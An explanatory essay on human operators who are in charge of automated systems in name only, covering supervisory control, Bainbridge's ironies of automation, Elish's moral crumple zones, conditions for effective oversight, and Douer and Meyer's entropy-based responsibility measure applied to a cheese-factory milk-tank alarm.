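# Human operators who are in charge of automated systems in name only

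## The operator who is in charge in name

A *nominal operator* is a person officially in charge of an automated system who has little practical ability to change its outcomes. Most highly automated systems still have a person in charge. An airliner has a captain, a power station has control-room operators, a car that steers itself has a driver, and a public office that scores applications by algorithm usually has an official who signs the decision. Some of these people regularly change what the machine does and improve the results. Others can seldom change anything that matters, because the machine is too fast, shows too little of its workings, or has been right for so long that hardly anyone could keep watching it closely.

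A driver is on the motorway in a car that keeps its lane and its distance correctly almost all the time. She keeps her hands on the wheel and watches. She may brake or steer whenever she likes, but on most trips she has no reason to. If the car hits another vehicle, the police, the insurer and the people in that vehicle will all want an explanation from her, and "the car was driving" will probably not satisfy them.

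Something close to this happened in a May 2016 crash that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016). A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another car in the left lane of a European highway. The car in front swerved right to avoid a parked van with its hazard lights on. The Tesla, which was tracking the speed of the car ahead but not its path, sped up and hit the van. The driver had done nothing, and explained that the car "did not brake as it normally does". Tesla responded to this and similar crashes by saying that it had warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and the two statements can both be true.

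### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the driver's job *supervisory control*, in which a machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explains that the term comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives staff general directives, and they turn these into detailed actions and summarise the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer fills much the same role as the staff. In the strict sense, the computer senses, acts and corrects itself with only blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that condenses data for display, or expands a short command into detailed actions without responding to the results as it goes. The supervisor may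 not know which of these the computer is doing, because she sees and acts through it either way.

Their simplest example is a lift operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The operator has real control because he can see the passenger, he knows what the doors are about to do, and the button works at once.

Larger systems lose these advantages one by one. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A driver who picks a destination and sets a cruising speed has done the planning and instructing, and those choices are clearly hers. Doubts about whether a supervisor is really in charge concern monitoring and intervening. Sheridan and Hennessy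 add that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that is happening, and might not be able to take it all in even with all the information available. They admit that engineers were still beginners at designing systems in which "a person nominally directs and oversees processes controlled by a computer". They use "nominally" as a plain description and do not suggest that anyone was pretending.

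A person is *in the loop* if the system needs her approval to act, and *on the loop* if the system acts unless she stops it. The motorway driver is on the loop for braking. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a scheme Tesla proposed in 2015 that would have put her in the loop for lane changes. She would have had to "sign off" on each one with the turn signal before the car made it. The distinction matters most when the person is distracted, because the system then waits if she is in the loop and keeps running if she is on it. But being in the loop guarantees less than it seems to, because a driver can approve every lane change without checking the mirror.

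Legal writers often use "human in the loop" loosely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the phrase as an individual "involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They chose this definition because it matches how most regulators think, though they call it problematic. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, require the person to have some meaningful influence over what happens in particular cases. A nominal operator would probably meet the first definition but would fail the second. People can therefore agree that a system "has a human in the loop" and disagree about whether anyone is overseeing it.

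Engineers have tried to be more exact by defining *levels of automation*. The best-known version is the ten-level scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which builds on an older scale by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the human. Nominal operators are in the middle of the scale. At level five the operator is in the loop, and the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. One level up, the operator is on the loop and has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level seven the computer acts first and tells the operator afterwards.

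Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. Rating each stage separately is more informative than giving the whole system one number. A hospital might leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor while software selects and ranks the findings she sees. She is officially the one who decides, but the software may have made much of the decision before she looks at the screen.

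The scale is limited here because it mostly records who has the right to make the final decision. A system that allows ten minutes for a veto and one that allows half a second are both at level six. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

### Control, authority, responsibility and liability

In ordinary speech "in charge" covers at least four things:

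- *Control* is the practical ability to change what the system does, in time and with the intended effect.
- *Authority* is the right, given by law or by an organisation, to decide or to overrule.
- *Responsibility* is being answerable for an outcome.
- *Liability* is legal exposure to damages or punishment.

The motorway driver has authority for the whole trip because she is always allowed to brake. Whether she has control depends on what goes wrong. If the car drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane on a clear road, she can feel it and correct it. If a parked van appears from behind the car ahead, her control depends on the *time budget*, the time between the first cue that she must intervene and the last moment when intervening can work. If she needs longer than that to notice the van, understand the danger and brake, she has authority but no control.

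It is hard to say which it was in the 2016 crash, because the Slate essay gives no timings. The van had its hazard lights on, and a driver who was steering for herself might well have stopped. But a driver who has learned over many uneventful trips that the car brakes by itself has some reason to wait a moment to see whether it will, which leaves her less time to act. The machine's good past performance can therefore reduce the driver's control even though her authority stays the same.

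Control without authority is less common, but a passenger who grabs the wheel has it for a second or two. The people who wrote the car's software are a more important case. They had no say over that particular journey, but they decided in advance how the car would respond when the vehicle ahead swerved. Elish argues that people this far removed from an accident may have as much control over the system's behaviour as the operator, or more, and that focusing on the operator hides their role.

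The driver is responsible in the sense that people will demand an account from her, whether or not she could have stopped in time. This differs from *causal responsibility*, which is how much a person contributed to the outcome. If braking was impossible, her causal responsibility for the failure to stop may be close to nil, even though she is the only person at the roadside whom anyone can question. Liability can fall on someone else, depending on the law. If the law requires a car's owner to pay damages, an owner asleep at home is liable for a crash he had no control over. If the manufacturer must pay instead, the driver may still have to explain herself but owe nothing.

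### Why keep an operator?

Crootof and colleagues sort the possible roles of a human in the loop into nine groups, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and "friction", which means slowing a system down on purpose. For machines such as cars, aircraft and power stations, there are five main reasons to have an operator who has little control.

Some operators serve as a safety backup because the machine cannot cope with everything. Sheridan and Hennessy give nuclear power stations as an example. In an extreme abnormality the emergency systems start electronically, but a person has to take the follow-up actions, and people manage the less threatening failures entirely. In 1984, engineers generally believed that a human supervisor did far better than any computer in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could express the computer's goals in equations.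 Computers have improved enormously since then, so that belief needs fresh testing for each system. There is still reason to have a human backup wherever designers cannot foresee every situation. This reason also places the greatest demands on the post, because an operator without control cannot serve as a backup.

The law sometimes requires a human to be involved in automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues, drawing on a survey by Ben Green, count more than forty government policies that require human oversight of or involvement in algorithmic decisions. The law can also encourage organisations to add a person without requiring it. They may do so because liability rules reward it, or because a decision with a human signature is harder to challenge. In all these cases, an organisation can satisfy the letter of a badly drafted rule just by filling the post. Crootof and colleagues complain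 that regulators often place humans "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the wider system to fail.

After an accident, society wants an explanation from somebody, and a machine cannot give one in a way that serves justice. Elish grants that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable, but she worries about which ones. In what she calls a *moral crumple zone*, an operator who had limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that blaming the operator protects the technology. This may happen unintentionally or by design.

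*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI systems, where failures are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility in ways that avoid "scapegoating". Neither argument implies that every blamed operator is innocent, so anyone who claims that an operator was wrongly blamed has to show how little that operator could have done.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because efficiency is not the only thing that counts. One of her reasons was cost, and another was that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". She offered no data for the remark about the public, and it may have been truer of some publics and some risks than of others.

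The remark concerns *legitimacy*, or whether people accept a decision-maker's right to decide. Appearances can help create it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues draw a comparison with the rule that judges must step aside even if they only look partial, which exists to protect public faith in the courts. They then sort automated systems by whether a human is in the loop and, separately, whether a human appears to be. They call a system that seems to involve human judgment but runs without it "skeuomorphic humanity", and their examples include chatbots and care robots that pass for people. A nominal operator is a stranger case of this, since a real person is present but only appears to influence the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues object to such arrangements because the people affected lose a proper chance to contest decisions, and because citizens cannot debate whether they want a task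 automated if they believe a human is still doing it.

**Bargaining over jobs.** Crootof and colleagues include "warm body" roles, in which the human stays chiefly to preserve the job. Bainbridge described a related pattern, in which workers whose skilled jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high wages as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified. She called such monitoring "very boring but very responsible". She did not measure the pattern, and it is little evidence of how many posts survive only to preserve jobs.

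### One post, several purposes

These reasons can overlap, so "symbolic" and "real" are better read as the ends of a scale than as two kinds of operator. A single control-room operator may deal with small faults every week, fill a place that a staffing rule demands, give a future inquiry someone to question, reassure the neighbours and hold a job that her union fought to keep. She may also have plenty of control over a slow leak but none over a failure that is over in two seconds, so her place on the scale can change during a shift. In Slate, Elish called pilots who take the blame in this way "largely totemic humans", but allowed that they might have had partial control. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues likewise concede that their table hides differences of degree, because a person can be more or less in the loop.

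An operator who serves as a safety backup needs practice, readable displays and enough time to act, while one who is there to answer for failure needs little more than to be named on the roster. If an employer cuts the training budget or installs a faster machine, the post may stop working as a backup but still serve its other purposes, possibly without anyone in the organisation noticing. This would be one way for a moral crumple zone to form by accident. We therefore can't judge from the job title or the rulebook how much control an operator has.

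Judging whether an operator is in charge in name only requires evidence about particular posts and particular kinds of failure. The evidence has to show how often the operator can notice a failure in time and improve the outcome and, where she can't, which other purpose keeps her in the post.

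## Why the work left to the operator is hard, and why blame collects there

Engineers often automate a process because they think the people running it are inefficient and unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge pointed out that the engineers then leave those same people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Because these tasks weren't chosen to suit human abilities, the operator may get "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought about the support she needs to do them.

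Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In an automated plant, the operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic controls and, if they fail, to take over or call someone more experienced. When she takes over, she is in a worse position to control the plant than she was before it was automated.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated system may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction. She also usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, when she needs more skill than normal and fewer other things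 to do.

The operator's knowledge of the plant also fades. People remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand. Nearly all of those staff will have retired by now.

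Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which is more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has to step in at once has had no time to form these.

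Watching is not much easier. Bainbridge, citing early vigilance studies, wrote that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for the resulting drift until the problem is beyond control.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A plant installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgment wasn't good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

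The claim that operators cannot check decisions they could not make themselves is probably too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A railway dispatcher who could not draw up the timetable herself can still see that it puts two trains on the same track at the same time. The claim is strongest where checking takes about as much effort as deciding, as it would when a computer adjusts dozens of interacting valves every second.

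### What Bainbridge proposed

For rare events that need a quick response, Bainbridge wanted alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. She admitted that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and that somebody still has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the system. Bainbridge also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual deterioration is hard to notice.

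To keep skills alive, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some may do so willingly. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Where manual control is impossible, operators need a simulator. A crude one can teach how the process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, so employers who train operators to follow instructions also expect them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't apply.

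Her advice on shutting down depends on how much time there is:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself.
- If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, she can shut it down by hand.
- For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses may buy her some time.
- If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

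The last of these gives the operator no part in stopping the fastest failures. By Bainbridge's reasoning, an organisation that names her as the backup for one of them makes her an operator in name only.

Bainbridge didn't claim to have solved the problem. The right mix of remedies varies with the plant, and people who are impressive problem solvers when they have time are less effective under pressure. A computer that has to work at a pace and by methods a person can follow may be less efficient. She suspected that the most successful systems, where operators rarely have to step in, might need the greatest investment in training, which an employer who automated to save on staff has little reason to welcome.

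### The human as a liability

Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, made a similar criticism of human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. They argue that the field has compared people with machines from the start, and so has treated variability in human performance as a liability. Its usual remedies are training, procedures, design and more automation, all meant to make people behave more predictably.

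Hollnagel and Dekker argue that designers work from an imagined version of the job, which always differs from the job people actually do, and that systems mostly function because people adjust to the difference. They describe an imagined worker who is compliant most of the time and creative when necessary. The design builds in the compliance but makes almost no formal provision for the creativity. They say there is ample evidence that breaking a procedure can be safer than following it in an unusual situation.

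They don't count how often improvising rescues a system and how often it makes things worse, and Bainbridge gives a reason to expect both. An operator who is out of practice will still improvise if she has to, but with less skill and knowledge. Human variability is therefore an asset only if the organisation also keeps the operator in practice. Hollnagel and Dekker observe that people often explain a failure by saying somebody didn't comply. An operator who departs from the procedure and fails is therefore easy to blame, but one who follows the wrong procedure to the end can also expect to be told she should have used her judgment.

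### How blame reaches the nearest person

According to Elish, blame collects on operators because they share control of an automated system with designers, managers and regulators, but responsibility has not spread in the same way. Her main example is aviation, where the autopilot controls most of a typical flight but US rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible.

Certification can make the mismatch worse. Under the US standards that Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If it hands over amid confusing warnings and the pilot needs longer than that, the autopilot has still met its standard. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Elish applies this argument to the 2009 crash of Air France flight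 447.

A certificate doesn't bind accident investigators, though, and Elish herself notes that the French report on that crash included the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes. She found the narrower focus on the pilots mainly in American news coverage. Her claims are about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States. She leaves aside theories of legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence the law.

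She also describes a contradiction in how people talk about automation. They regard the machine as safer than the human until something goes wrong, and then they expect the human to be safer. In 1986, for example, a newspaper quoted an expert who promised that the new Airbus A320 would protect passengers "from any dumb moves by the pilot". By the time something goes wrong, the operator has had little of the practice that Bainbridge thought necessary.

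Blame can also fall on people who aren't operating the system. According to Google's published accident record for its self-driving test cars between 2015 and 2017, human drivers were largely at fault, but a surprising number of the crashes were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. She more or less admits that this is a guess, but if she is right, those drivers took the blame for a misunderstanding that the car helped cause.

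Elish doesn't expect a moral crumple zone in every automated system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. According to Elish, the accidents happened when a technician rapidly entered an incorrect series of commands. The machine then released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician delivered further doses. It would have been easy to call this operator error, but the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal radiation dose to a "Computer Mistake".

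Elish contrasts the Therac-25 accidents with those in which operators took the blame. She expects operators to be blamed mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when the press needs an explanation before any inquiry has finished. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer. The technician also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except from patients who reported pain. The software had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447, she argues, the automation largely performed as designed, and the trouble lay in the design or in how people and machine worked together.

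These conditions are plausible, but the Therac-25 differed from the other cases in all of them at once, so this one counterexample can't show which of them matters. If the story had broken on the day of the first overdose, the technician might have taken the blame. Blaming a manufacturer also doesn't settle who within it was responsible. Elish notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the same accidents to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a product that it is hard to single anyone out.

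### Responsibility without authority

Elish's pilots formally have full authority but may lack control. An organisation can also make someone answerable for an outcome without giving her the right to change it, or give her that right and then discourage her from using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of oversight arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and mentions productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's outputs quickly. A reviewer with such a target is allowed to reject any output, but falls behind each time she stops to examine one.

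*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples. If an overseer has to file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let a bad output through because she doesn't think she can justify her doubts in writing. Accountability should encourage care, but here it discourages her from intervening. The other example is a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings and also to invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranks lower, the two duties conflict.

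A person can also be responsible for a result but have little say over the equipment. Hollnagel and Dekker recount a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams given new patient monitors. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure during heart bypass, the teams had to reconfigure the display before every operation, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. They were responsible for the patient and also had to compensate for the monitor's design. Someone who looked only at the successful operations would have had little reason to notice this extra work.

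### Tests for real control

Philosophers have tried to define real control, partly because of the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) first argue that having a person present is not enough. That person may influence one part of a system but not the part that matters morally, or may only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference may not understand what the machine can do.

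They propose two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that one can always trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons for braking or giving way and still fail to track the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. On their reading, tracing also requires that human to understand the system's capabilities and to be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility.

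That human doesn't have to be the operator. A system could pass both tests, and so count as being under "meaningful human control", because its designers understood it well and built it to respond to the right reasons, even if the person at the controls could change nothing. This may be good for society, and it would direct questions to the people best placed to answer them.

Sterz and colleagues ask about the overseer herself. In their account she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

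- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

An overseer lacks causal power if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores her decisions by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so if supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer fails this condition through no fault of her own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats stimulating work and autonomy as requirements of the job, though an employer might see them as perks.

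According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. On this view, an operator who lacked any of them wasn't morally responsible for failing to prevent the accident, and people who blame her anyway are making the mistake that Elish describes. There is some evidence that overseers sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The result concerns what people felt, which may differ from what they could have done.

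Baum and colleagues take a different view of responsibility for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each action, she loses the benefit of the agent, and if she only reviews patterns afterwards, she will miss some harms until it is too late. They want her to set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, and to revise them after inspecting what happened. She is then answerable for the results even without fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is reasonable for someone who writes the rules, but it would be much harder to defend for an employee who inherits another person's settings and never had that opportunity.

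Gaube and colleagues split the overseer's job into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, she needs the right information to be available, and she has to detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs permission, skill and willingness, and a suitable intervention has to be feasible at that moment. This closely resembles the 2024 account, which they openly build on. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on all three of these oversight papers, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

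### Five questions

For the purpose of deciding whether an operator is in charge in more than name, these conditions reduce to five plain questions about a particular post and a particular kind of failure:

1. Does the operator know what is happening?
2. Does she have time to act?
3. Does she have means that work?
4. Does she have the skill to use them?
5. Is she free to refuse what the machine proposes?

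Knowing what is happening requires being able to stay attentive, as well as having a display that shows the right things. Sterz and colleagues don't list time separately, since they treat time pressure as weakening knowledge and causal power. Time deserves its own question because a machine can become too fast for its operator while her training, screen and stop button stay the same. Sterz and colleagues also leave competence out of their definition and treat it as making the other conditions more likely. Bainbridge's argument is a good reason to ask about competence directly, because skill can fade without any visible change in the job.

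Whether an operator is free to refuse depends on targets, conflicting duties and the fear of having to justify an override. Control doesn't require good intentions, so an operator who could stop the machine but doesn't care to still has control and is misusing it. That is a different problem from being in charge in name only.

An operator can lose control over a kind of failure if just one of the five conditions isn't met, so it matters how often all five hold together. Suppose that each condition holds in nine cases out of ten. If the conditions always fail in the same cases, all five hold together 90% of the time, but if no two ever fail in the same case, they do so only 50% of the time. We can't tell from theory which is closer to the truth, and the nine in ten is invented for the example. Bainbridge explains why skills should fade but not how many operators have lost them, and Elish chose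 her accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which operators caught a machine's errors and research in which they missed them. Estimating how often each happens requires observing operators at work, including on days when nothing goes wrong.

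## Measuring how much an operator contributes to the outcome

One way to estimate an operator's contribution is to ask how well somebody who saw only the machine's output could predict what the operator did. If the prediction is always right, the operator added nothing of her own. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used this idea to build a measure of causal responsibility, by which they mean the share of the outcome that comes from the human alone.

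The measure uses *entropy*, which is a way of putting a number on uncertainty. Suppose you have to guess whether an official will approve the next application. If she approves half of them, you are as uncertain as you can be between two options, and the entropy is 1 bit. If she approves 99 in every 100, you will nearly always guess right, and the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. If she approves them all, it is zero. In general, for an action X whose possible values have probabilities p(x):

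H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Now suppose you can see the software's recommendation before you guess. If the official tends to follow it, you will be less uncertain. The *conditional entropy* H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about her action X that remains once you know the machine's output Y. Douer and Meyer divide what remains by what there was to begin with:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

A score of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines what she does. A score of 1 means that her actions are statistically independent of the output. To work it out from a log of decisions, one can use H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. (Three later papers on the model print H(X) instead of H(Y) at the end of this formula, which is a mistake.)

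An operator who has the last word on every decision can still have a low score. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who can overrule it either way. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has some information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, her score falls below 20%, and at three times as good it is close to zero. When the two are equally able, she scores 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what she can already see.

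The operator should also rely less on the machine if she and its designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are. With a machine three times as good as she is, such a disagreement raises her score from under 10% to 40–50%.

### The milk tank

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Each of the factory's thirty milk tanks has a sensor that reports when the tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes that tank, he ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts producing green product.

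Each tank empties 4.8 times a day on average, so the thirty tanks produce nearly 3,900 alerts in a working month. One of these is false, so 99.975% are true. The operator's only independent evidence is his memory of when he last filled the tank. The operators estimated that they could judge correctly 90% of the time whether a tank was empty, though nobody seems to have checked this.

Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead leave the control room for fifteen minutes, climb a ladder and look inside. If the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

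If the operator agrees with the alert, he should flush the tank. Out of a million alerts, 250 are false, and he will doubt 225 of those. But he will also doubt 99,975 of the true ones, so his doubts are right only about 0.2% of the time. When he doubts an alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels if he flushes anyway and about 748 if he goes to look.

He should therefore flush the tank whatever he thinks. The alert settles what he does, H(X|Y) is zero, and so is his score.

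This result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Inspection is worthwhile only if the chance that the tank still holds milk exceeds 750/(750 + 5,040), or about 13%. The operator's doubt would raise the chance that high only if about 1.6% of all alerts were false, some 65 times the actual rate, or if his memory were right about 99.8% of the time.

The score of zero applies only to this fault. The same operators also connect pipes to the milk lorries, check other faults in person and call in maintenance staff, and Douer and colleagues didn't score any of that work.

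### What the dairy's staff thought

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the dairy: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer.

In the first incident, an operator flushed a tank as soon as the alert appeared, destroying 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The operator who answered the questionnaire thought his fictional colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four respondents thought the fictional operator had acted wrongly and was fully or almost fully responsible.

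In the second, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert came at a more plausible time. The supervisor and both managers now assigned him only part of the responsibility, while the production worker still assigned all of it.

In the third, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the tank empty. The trip cost 750 shekels. Most of the five approved, although three held him responsible for the delay. So the staff were more comfortable with the choice that loses money on average than with the one that saves it. An operator who checked every alert he doubted would make nearly 390 needless trips a month, costing about 290,000 shekels, to save at most one tank of milk.

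Five respondents are too few to show how common such attitudes are, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. Some of the five also had a stake in the matter. The production worker, for instance, complained that these mistakes made extra work for the line.

The supervisor reasonably pointed out that the operator could have called him before flushing, an option the calculation leaves out. Tanks last about four hours, so anyone who knew that this one had been full half an hour earlier had far better evidence than an operator's ordinary memory. But the operator didn't know that, and the control room gets about 144 of these alerts a day. On the dairy's figures, checking a routine alert prevents an average loss of about 1.3 shekels, so even a phone call would be worth making every time only if it cost less than that. A screen showing when each tank was last filled would probably help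 more than blaming the operator.

The staff may also have been judging something different from what Resp measures. Douer and Meyer discuss another model, in which a person's responsibility for a single past event is 1/(N+1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action made the difference. In the first incident N is zero, because the milk would have survived if the operator hadn't pressed the button. His responsibility is therefore 1, the highest possible, although the same action scores 0 on Resp.

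I don't think these scores conflict.

The measure 1/(N+1) is calculated for one past event whose course is known, while Resp is an average over all the alerts an operator can expect. Douer and Meyer prefer the average because they want to help people design systems. But an accident inquiry concerns a single event, and a Resp of zero doesn't prove that the operator was powerless in that event. The dairy operator could have saved the milk, but he had no good reason to take the action that would have saved it.

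### Influence and good judgement

A high score isn't necessarily a sign of good work. Imagine software that recommends approval for half of all applications and is wrong 1% of the time, equally often in each direction. Reviewers could treat its recommendations in several ways:

| What the reviewer does | Resp | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 99% |
| Reverses 1% of them at random | 0.08 | 98% |
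| Reverses exactly the 1% that are wrong | 0.08 | 100% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 1% |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

Resp measures a reviewer's independent influence on the outcome, whether or not that influence does any good. The reviewer who catches every error gets the same score as the one who intervenes at random, and the one who decides by coin toss scores higher than both. Override rates have much the same limitation. A reviewer who studies each case carefully and always agrees with the software also scores zero, even if she would have stopped a bad recommendation.

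Averaging is also a problem when the operator is a safety backup. An operator who overrules the machine once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.001 if its recommendations are evenly split. The score is the same whether that one decision prevented a disaster or a minor delay.

The model also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a power surge shorted ten of the dairy's sensors at once, the operator would probably realize that ten tanks can't all have emptied together. The monthly false-alert rate would then be a poor guide to what he should do.

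Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they also leave out time. This is why, in their weapon example, an operator in the loop can get the same score as one on the loop. Resp mostly helps answer one of the five questions about real control, which is whether the operator knows something the machine doesn't. It doesn't measure whether she has enough time to use that knowledge.

### Laboratory tests

The scores so far describe an ideally rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment on how real people behave, in which 60 students played factory inspectors. The students used the height of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective, while an automated aid showed a red or green signal. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. The experimenters could make a student better or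 worse at the task by changing the overlap. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid and 100 with an accurate one.

| Student's ability | Aid's ability | Resp if rational | Resp measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model ranked the four conditions correctly, but it was far off for low-ability students with an accurate aid. These students relied too much on their own judgment of the rectangles. They would have done better to copy the aid, so their extra influence made the results worse.

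In a second experiment, 30 low-ability students again had too much influence with the accurate aid (43%, against an ideal 12%). They also used an equally sensitive aid that was set to let almost no defects through but flagged 65% of the good items. The students sensibly relied on this aid less, and their influence rose to 85%, against an ideal 73%.

Unlike real operators, the students had little or no training, fatigue or other duties. Still, the experiments suggest that people may interfere with a superior machine more than they should, so an operator with a low theoretical score won't necessarily leave the machine alone.

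### Judging oneself and others

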